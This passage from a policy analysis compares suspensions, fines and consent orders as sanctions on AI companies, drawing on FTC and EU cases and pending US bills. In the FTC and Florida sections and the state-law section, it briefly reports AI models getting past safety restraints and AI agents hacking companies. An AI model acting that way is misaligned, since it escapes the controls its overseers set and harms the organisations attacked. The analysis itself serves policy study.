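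The FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum in January 2021 and finalized it in May. The company paid no penalty, but it had to delete the photos it had promised to delete, the face data of users who had not consented, and any face recognition models developed with users' pictures. Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, called this an important change of course, because in 2019 the commission had let Facebook and Google keep technology built with improperly obtained data.

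Having to delete a whole model can cost a company more than it gained from breaking the law. Suppose a model is worth €1 million, and €300,000 of that comes from photos the company had no right to use. If the company lost only the €300,000 when caught, using the photos would still be profitable on average, because it would keep the money whenever it wasn't caught. If it loses the whole model, using the photos becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 30%.

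Everalbum probably lost much less than the full value of its model, because it had closed Ever in August 2020 and released a new model, trained without Ever's photos, a month later. Paravision, its face recognition business, said the order "reflects a change that has already taken place" (Biometric Update, *FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous, warns against federal privacy pre-emption*). The investigation may have prompted that change, although in *Why We Are Closing the Ever Photo Storage Service*, Paravision gave Ever's failure to compete as a reason for closing it.

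An order to delete a large language model could hurt its users more than a short suspension, because the maker could not retrain the model in a month and users would lose the service in the meantime.

Everalbum's conduct also provides some evidence about deterrence. In May 2018 it began letting users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union choose whether to turn on face recognition. The three states had laws on biometric data, and the GDPR took effect that month. Other users did not get this choice for another 11 months. Chopra concluded that the company took greater care where specific laws applied. This is only one company, but its app and managers were the same everywhere, so legal risk is the most likely reason for the difference.

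### Rite Aid's five-year ban

From 2012 to 2020 the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. In December 2023 the company agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years.

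The Rite Aid ban is in effect a suspension about 65 times as long as the one Italy imposed on ChatGPT, but it barely affected customers, because the stores stayed open and shoppers had never asked for the cameras. It came three years after the period covered by the complaint, so it mainly prevented the company from starting again.

Rite Aid was already under a 2010 order on data security, which the FTC also accused it of violating. The commission could have sought a penalty but announced none. Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, so its creditors would have borne much of any fine. A ban on one practice was a more useful sanction against a company that could not pay. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, when most of the ban's term remained.

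The order also required the chief executive to certify each year that the company was complying. This is similar to requiring signed accident reports, which might have helped at Cruise.

### Rytr's order, undone after a year

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details that users had not supplied and that would therefore almost certainly be false. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature, and the commission approved the order on 16 December 2024, with two Republican commissioners dissenting. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Using AI for Product Reviews and Testimonials* notes that the order includes the usual twenty years of compliance reporting.

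The FTC's final order against Rytr lasted just over a year. On 22 December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to set it aside, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons. The first is that the complaint had not described a violation, because it never alleged that anyone had published the false reviews or that Rytr knew of such use. The second is that the original order unduly burdened AI innovation, contrary to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a review of past FTC orders. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action under that part of the plan.

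The first reason is a serious legal objection, and no judge had tested the complaint because Rytr settled. But the commission's membership had changed since 2024, while the facts had not. Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in 2024, was now chairman, and the new order repeated much of his dissent.

Rytr gave up its feature for a year under an order that the commission now considers baseless. A company that expects friendlier commissioners within months therefore has a reason to prolong negotiations instead of signing.

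### Facebook, fourteen years on

Facebook, now called Meta, is a long-running test of whether consent orders change conduct. The company accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012. Seven years later the FTC (2019) charged it with violating that order by deceiving users about their control over their personal data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 26 days of its revenue that year, and to change how it supervised privacy internally.

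The new order took effect in 2020. By May 2023 an independent assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy programme, according to IAPP's *FTC moves to ban Meta from profiting off data of users*. The FTC proposed to bar the company from making money from the data of users under 18, which could also stop it from using that data to train AI. Meta disputes the FTC's power to rewrite the settlement. In April 2026 it was still trying to stop the proceedings after a setback in an appeals court (Yuan and Swift, 2026, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening*).

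Nobody can know how Facebook would have behaved without the FTC's orders. The second order made Facebook's faults easier to find by giving an outside assessor access to the company. But the 2012 order did not prevent the conduct that led to the $5 billion penalty, and three years after the assessor's findings the FTC still had not secured the remedy it wanted.

### The subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

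On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, as first reported in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). In each demand, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The investigation had become public two weeks earlier, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

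OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). The FTC also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Axios report. By early December, the FTC appears to have announced no complaint against or settlement with OpenAI or Anthropic.

If the FTC finds that an AI company misled customers about safety, the likely result is a consent order without a fine, as with Everalbum. The law on deception also gives companies a reason not to publish detailed safety commitments, because it punishes broken promises and detailed commitments give the FTC more to check.

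### How often European authorities impose fines

European data protection authorities can fine a first offence, but they seldom do. The campaign group noyb analysed statistics from the European Data Protection Board and found that 1.3% of the authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) gives rates from 6.84% in Slovakia to 0.03% in the Netherlands, with Ireland at 0.26%.

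These figures do not measure a lawbreaker's chance of being fined. Many complaints have no merit, or the company settles the matter with the person who complained, so the rate for complaints about real violations is probably higher. But many violations never lead to a complaint, which lowers the chance of a fine. If that chance were 1.3%, a violation worth €100,000 would be profitable on average unless the fine exceeded €7.7 million.

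Noyb also asked data protection professionals what influences their companies. About 67% said that a fine on their own company would lead its managers to comply more, and 61.5% said the same of fines on other organisations. These answers support the theory of deterrence, but they are self-reported, and the respondents may be biased because their advice has more influence when fines are common. Economists have measured how developers behaved during the ChatGPT ban, but they do not seem to have measured how AI companies behave after a fine or a consent order.

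### How little Ireland has collected

Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In 2024 its Data Protection Commission said it had collected €19.9 million of the €3.26 billion in fines it had imposed since 2020, or 0.6% (The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024)). By April 2026 the total imposed had risen to €4.04 billion, but the commission had still collected only about €20 million, according to *Fines*, its public list of every penalty.

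Organisations have paid 21 of the fines on the list. One was a €17 million fine on Meta. The other 20 total about €3.1 million and fell largely on councils, health bodies, banks and small companies. Every fine above €17 million is under appeal.

Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court decides. The commission told TheStory.ie for *Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected* (2026) that many of the appeals depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's Court of Justice, and that it considered none of the fines uncollectable. The 0.6% collection rate therefore reflects delay more than failure to collect. Companies still benefit from the delay, since if Meta can earn 3% a year on the €1.2 billion it was fined in May 2023, each year of appeal earns it €36 million.

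### Amazon's annulled fine

Some of these fines may never be paid. In 2021 Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million for using people's data to target advertising without a valid legal basis, and ordered it to change its practices. A tribunal upheld the decision in March 2025, but a higher court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026, six days before the Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's.

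The court agreed with most of the CNPD's findings against Amazon, but it annulled the fine because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled, after the CNPD's decision, that an authority must establish at least negligence before it fines a company. Theodore Christakis wrote for the Cross-Border Data Forum that the CNPD had also failed to assess properly whether the fine was proportionate. The case went back to the CNPD, which may impose a new fine.

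The CNPD (2026) pointed out that Amazon had already complied with the order to change its practices by the time of the hearing. The order therefore achieved its purpose without Amazon having paid the fine, much as the Garante's conditions changed ChatGPT long before the Garante imposed its fine. The threat of the €746 million fine may still have encouraged Amazon to comply.

### What delay and annulment do to deterrence

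The first section's condition for deterrence, p × F > G, assumes that a company pays its fine immediately and for certain. If a court annuls the fine with probability v, and the company pays after n years and discounts future money at a yearly rate r, the condition becomes

p × (1 − v) × F ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ > G.

If a violation earns a company €100,000 and has a one in ten chance of being fined, the fine must exceed €1 million to deter it. If courts also overturn one fine in four on appeal, payment takes five years and the company discounts at 10% a year, the fine must exceed €2.15 million. For a start-up whose investors expect 30% a year, it must exceed about €4.95 million, which the start-up probably could not pay. Slow fines are therefore weakest against young companies, while a suspension costs them money from the first day.

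### The three tools compared

| | Suspension order | Fine | Consent decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks: 2 days for DeepSeek in Italy, 22 for Cruise | Years: 19 months for OpenAI, about two years for Amazon, plus appeals | Months or years: 11 months for Cruise's, over three years for Rite Aid's |
| Certainty | High if the regulator can enforce it, low against a foreign site that ignores it | Low for large companies until appeals end | High once signed, but a first offence often costs no money |
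| Cost to users | The whole service, unless the order covers one feature | None directly | Usually one feature, or the whole service if the company must delete its model |
| Cost to small companies | Can use up their runway | Limited by law, but sometimes more than they own | Audits and reports, for up to 20 years |
| Chance of reversal | Small, because most orders end before a court rules | Considerable, as Amazon and OpenAI showed | Small in court, but new officials may drop it |
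| Effect on self-reporting | Discourages it when a report is likely to bring an order | Can encourage it if reporting reduces the fine | Encourages it under the order, and does little beforehand |

The high chance that a court will reverse a fine is partly a strength. Two courts examined Amazon's case, and OpenAI had a written defence and a hearing before its fine, but it had neither before its suspension. When a court annuls a fine, the state returns the money or releases the guarantee, but it can't return the customers a company lost during an unlawful suspension. The argument for a penalty that a court can undo is therefore stronger when the evidence is weaker.

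Fines can also match the harm much more closely. An authority can double a fine for a fault that affected twice as many people, and under the GDPR it must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 6,521 notifications of data breaches in 2025 and issued only ten final decisions on all subjects, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The model in the first section predicts that companies will come forward when a report carries so little risk of punishment. But the GDPR makes these notifications compulsory, and half of them concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person, so they are weak evidence of how companies handle faults that could embarrass them.

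Consent decrees could also improve how suspensions end. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic made promises that a consent order would have put in a public document, with a penalty for each breach. DeepSeek's commitments to Italy's competition authority already work similarly.

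## New laws and bills that allow suspension

In most of the earlier cases, authorities stopped AI services with powers written for other purposes, such as data protection or export control. The European Union now has a power specifically to withdraw AI models, and several American bills would create one. Such a power needs to fix the problems seen in the earlier cases, where orders came without warning or published conditions, foreign companies could ignore them, small companies risked closure, and companies had little reason to report their own faults.

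### The European Commission's power over models

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, separately from the products that companies build on them. These models can do many different tasks. Their makers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a maker comply with these duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

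Because only the Commission can use Article 93, a company cannot change its regulator by opening a subsidiary in Dublin, as OpenAI in effect did during the Italian case. The company normally has at least ten working days to give its views before a decision, unless the matter is urgent. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" and make the company's promises binding, much as Italy's competition authority did with DeepSeek. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

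The Act gives much less detail about when a withdrawal is justified. The Commission can demand safeguards against a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can have the model withdrawn if it finds this "necessary and appropriate". The test for the harsher measure is therefore vaguer, although proportionality would require the Commission to explain why safeguards were not enough. Article 93 also sets no maximum length for a withdrawal.

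The AI Act also does not let the Commission order network operators to block a model, so a company with no assets in Europe could ignore a withdrawal order, as DeepSeek largely ignored the Garante's order. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The Commission does not appear to have withdrawn any model in the first four months of enforcement.

### The national procedure for risky products

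Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products. A national authority that suspects a system of endangering people's health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to repair or withdraw it. The authority restricts or bans the system in its own country only if the company fails to act.

This is close to a Chinese rectification period. It would have given OpenAI enough time in 2023, when the company met the Garante's seven conditions for ChatGPT in 17 days. Luka would have missed the deadline, because it took 57 days to report that Replika had an age gate.

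The national authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about a ban. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take suitable measures too. If one objects, the Commission decides. Indonesia and Malaysia lacked this coordination when they blocked Grok. However, one authority's mistake could shut a European start-up out of its whole market.

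National authorities have been able to use the procedure since August 2026, but they still have few rules to enforce with it. The package of amendments that banned "nudification" tools also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Until those duties apply, authorities can use Article 79 mainly against practices the Act bans and breaches of its transparency rules. Data protection authorities keep their GDPR powers, so they can still issue an order like the one against ChatGPT.

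### Lower fines for small companies, but no shorter suspensions

Article 99 limits fines for most breaches of the rules on AI systems to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. The company in the first section, with revenue of €30,000 a day, therefore faces a fine of at most €328,500 instead of €15 million.

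The Act has no equivalent relief for suspension, although suspension is more likely than a fine to close a small company. It requires member states to consider small companies' economic viability when they set penalties, but Article 79 gives a start-up the same 15 working days as a multinational and lets a ban last as long for both. If the example company were suspended across its whole market, its lost revenue would exceed its maximum fine on the eleventh day, and it would run out of money on the fortieth.

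A better rule would link the length of an order to the company's means. For example, an authority might have to review a ban on a small company every two weeks and consider whether limiting new customers would be enough. The rule would need an exception for services with no lawful use worth protecting, such as Clothoff, whose harm came from its ordinary business.

### The AI Regulator Act

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 23 September 2026 the Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch released a proposal for a Federal Digital Commission, which would review the most advanced models before release. Bennet calls this review "pre-clearance" in his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. According to Quasa's *AI Regulator Act* (2026), the commission could pause the public distribution of a model that could pose a catastrophic risk for up to six months, or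 until adequate safeguards were in place. It could also fine a company that broke the rules up to 15% of its previous year's worldwide revenue, five times the percentage for Article 93 fines.

A pause before release disrupts users much less than a shutdown afterwards, because nobody relies on the model for work yet. The June order against Claude Fable 5 took away a model that customers had already adopted, if only for three days. Under pre-clearance, the argument over Amazon's jailbreak might have taken place before the launch, although testers at Anthropic and in the government had not stopped the release.

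The phrase "up to six months, or until" is ambiguous. If six months is a firm limit, a developer could wait out the pause without repairing anything. If the commission can continue the pause until it is satisfied with the safeguards, the limit has little effect. Quasa interprets six months as the maximum, with the pause ending earlier if safeguards are in place. But certification is a separate decision, so a commission that still had doubts after six months could perhaps refuse to certify the model.

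The proposal would also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the commission, but a developer that reports one shortly before a launch gives the commission grounds for a pause. The proposal would better encourage honest reporting if developers that reported promptly and had a workable repair normally received a shorter pause.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiations

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). The proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Two days after the proposal, the government switched off Anthropic's models.

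In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the risk of catastrophe was imminent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also objected that the draft would override some state laws and would not require evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June the company had wanted any override to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

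Anthropic's experience in June gives it a good argument for involving a judge, since a court would at least have made officials describe the bypass in writing. The experience also gives the company an obvious interest in a standard that officials would rarely meet. Amazon's finding probably would not have met that standard, judging by tests Anthropic later ran on weaker models.

"Imminent" harm is difficult to prove before a release, because officials can rarely show that a catastrophe is about to happen, only that a model could help to cause one. Once the model is out, an attacker may already have what they need. A test of serious and probable harm, with a judge who must decide within days, would still protect against arbitrary orders without requiring proof that comes too late. Without licensed evaluators, the judge would also have to choose between rival experts with little guidance on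 whom to trust. California took the opposite approach in September, when its governor signed a law that sets up a framework for certifying independent evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The same dispute has held up a bipartisan bill from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which Semafor described as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to Newsquawk's summary of a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, sources said the senators were close to an agreement when Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions and pressed for a requirement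 that companies disclose risks publicly.

A House bill from July would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Another, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would put something like the last part of the proportionality test into American law. The bill combines an emergency power with incident reports and would require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the text. Officials lacked evidence before the emergency in June, and regular audits could provide it in future.

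None of these proposals has become law. Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The administration instead signed a voluntary accord with the largest companies that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee at the end of the year. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

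### Florida asks a judge

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to get a similar result without a new law. He sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. The case went to a federal court, which sent it back to state court in September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026)). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit continues.

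His request would leave ChatGPT running for adults, although some headlines said he wanted to block it. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists his demands. OpenAI would have to stop developing new models without independent safeguards, keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting its safety. The chatbot would also have to stop talking in the first person and stop prolonging conversations to hold people's attention. Development could resume once a third party had approved the safeguards, according to *Florida authorities ask court to block OpenAI's ChatGPT over safety issues* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by the Dominican Republic Post.

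To win a temporary injunction, the state must show, among other things, that it is likely to succeed at trial and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. The parts of the request about children and advertising fit a consumer protection case fairly well, but the part about new models fits badly, since people in Florida cannot have been deceived about a product that does not yet exist. That part would also let one county judge restrict research in California that affects customers everywhere.

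Uthmeier's evidence included incidents OpenAI had described in which its models got past safety restraints. It also included an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Most of those examined had caused no known real-world harm. Uthmeier also argued in the motion that OpenAI had endorsed the injunction by calling for regulation. OpenAI replied that it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry".

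This will worry other companies more than the request itself will. Consumer protection law has no rule protecting a company that admits a fault. A general counsel who reads the motion will probably advise the company to describe its next incident as briefly as the law allows. The court had apparently not ruled by early December, more than two months after the request.

### California and New York

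The leading state laws on the most advanced models rely on reporting requirements and fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around published safety plans and names similar legislation in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

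Neither California nor New York can suspend a model under these laws, which encourages honest reporting because a company loses little by making a report that cannot lead to a suspension. But California may pass reports to the federal government, which could then order one. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $50 million, and a hidden fault has a 20% chance of being discovered and leading to a suspension. Without a fine for hiding faults, the developer reports only if the chance of a suspension after a report is 20% or less. A $1 million fine raises that threshold only to 20.4%.

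California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers, for instance, a loss of control that injures someone, but probably not a jailbreak that testers find before anyone is hurt. But the law protects employees who assess safety risks and report them, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protection is useful when managers don't listen. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported in September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

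The sponsors of the strongest state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026)). Under these laws, a state would learn of the next such incident, but the laws would not give it the power to stop the model.

### Whether to ask a court first

The main dispute is whether officials should need a judge's approval before suspending a service, or be able to suspend it and defend the order later. Immediate suspension prevents harm while the court deliberates, but requiring approval first protects the company and its users if officials are wrong.

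Let π be the chance that the fault is real, h the harm it does each day and c the daily cost of taking the service offline. If officials must ask first, the court needs t days to decide. If they act first, R days pass before a court reviews the order. Assuming the court always decides correctly, acting first is better when

π × (h − c) × t > (1 − π) × c × R.

Each day offline costs the company and users of the chatbot from the first section €80,000. Suppose officials are right half the time and a court takes five days to rule on a suspension. If a court also reviews urgent orders within five days, suspending the chatbot before the court rules is better when the fault does more than €160,000 of harm a day. If the review takes 30 days, the harm has to exceed €560,000 a day.

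Quick review therefore matters more than whether officials or a court acts first. A sensible law would let officials act at once and make the order lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it. Temporary restraining orders in American federal courts already work this way. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days at most, though the court can extend it once for the same period. Asking a court first can also be quick. In 2024, an urgent application by Ireland's regulator led X to stop using Europeans' posts.

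Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is more concerned with which officials decide. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he favours a body of about five members, independent of the president, to reduce political pressure. But he thinks the Supreme Court's recent rulings make it unlikely that Congress can create one. A president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. The reversal of Rytr's order and the quarrel between Anthropic and the administration suggest that political pressure is a real problem. If Congress can't insulate the regulator from it, review by a judge becomes more valuable.

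### How long an order should last

An open-ended suspension gives a company a strong reason to repair its product, but investors cannot estimate what it will cost. A fixed term makes the cost easier to estimate, but the company can wait for it to end without repairing anything. The right length also depends on the fault. Six months would have been far too long for ChatGPT's missing privacy notice and might be too short for a model that helps to design weapons.

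Fixed terms that the authority can renew avoid most of this, provided it has to show at each renewal which of its conditions the company has not met. The authority would then have to act to extend a suspension.

Most American proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's June plan, the FRONTIER Act's strictest rules and California's duties to publish safety plans apply only to companies with large revenue or spending, which could usually survive a pause. This avoids closing start-ups, but it also exempts firms like those behind Replika and Clothoff, whose harms did not meet the bills' definition of catastrophic.

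### Who gets credit for reporting a fault

Many of these laws and bills require reports, but few reward reporting. The EU AI Act goes furthest in rewarding it. When authorities set a fine for an AI system, they must consider whether the company notified them of the breach, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches they learn about through their work. But notifying authorities only reduces the fine. Nothing in Articles 79 or 93 makes a withdrawal less likely or shorter for a company that came forward, although withdrawal is the more dangerous sanction for a start-up. Outside researchers have little protection anywhere.

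A legislature could fix this with a short clause requiring the authority to offer a rectification period to any company that reports a fault before the authority learns of it and limits the danger at once. The clause would not apply if people faced serious and immediate harm. In the reporting model, this lowers q, the chance of suspension after a report, which a larger fine cannot do. The clause would need to exclude companies that repeatedly report the same fault, as Southwest Airlines' case showed in aviation.

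| Text and status in December 2026 | Who decides | Evidence needed | Notice and chance to correct | Length | Appeal | Incentive to hide faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93: enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Ten working days to respond, unless urgent; talks optional | No limit | EU courts | Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, with no promise of a milder order |
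| EU AI Act, Article 79: available, but most high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 or later | National authority; Commission if countries disagree | A risk to people and a breach of the Act | Up to 15 working days to correct | No limit | National courts | Reporting can reduce a fine, not a ban |
| AI Regulator Act: proposal | New federal commission | Potential for catastrophic risk without adequate safeguards | Review before release | Up to six months, or until safeguards are in place | Ordinary court review, unless Congress limits it | Developers must report serious incidents |
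| Anthropic's draft: under revision | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Court proceedings | For the court to set | Higher court | Anthropic supports compulsory public disclosure of risks |
| Florida's motion: apparently undecided | State judge | Likely breach of state law and irreparable harm | Court proceedings | Until a third party approves safeguards, for new models | Higher court | Ignored; OpenAI's own disclosures serve as evidence |
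| California law, in force; New York law, from January 2027 | No power to suspend; courts impose fines | Breach of the reporting or publication duties | Deadlines for reports | Does not apply | Higher court | Reports are compulsory and cannot lead to a state suspension under these laws; California also protects safety staff |
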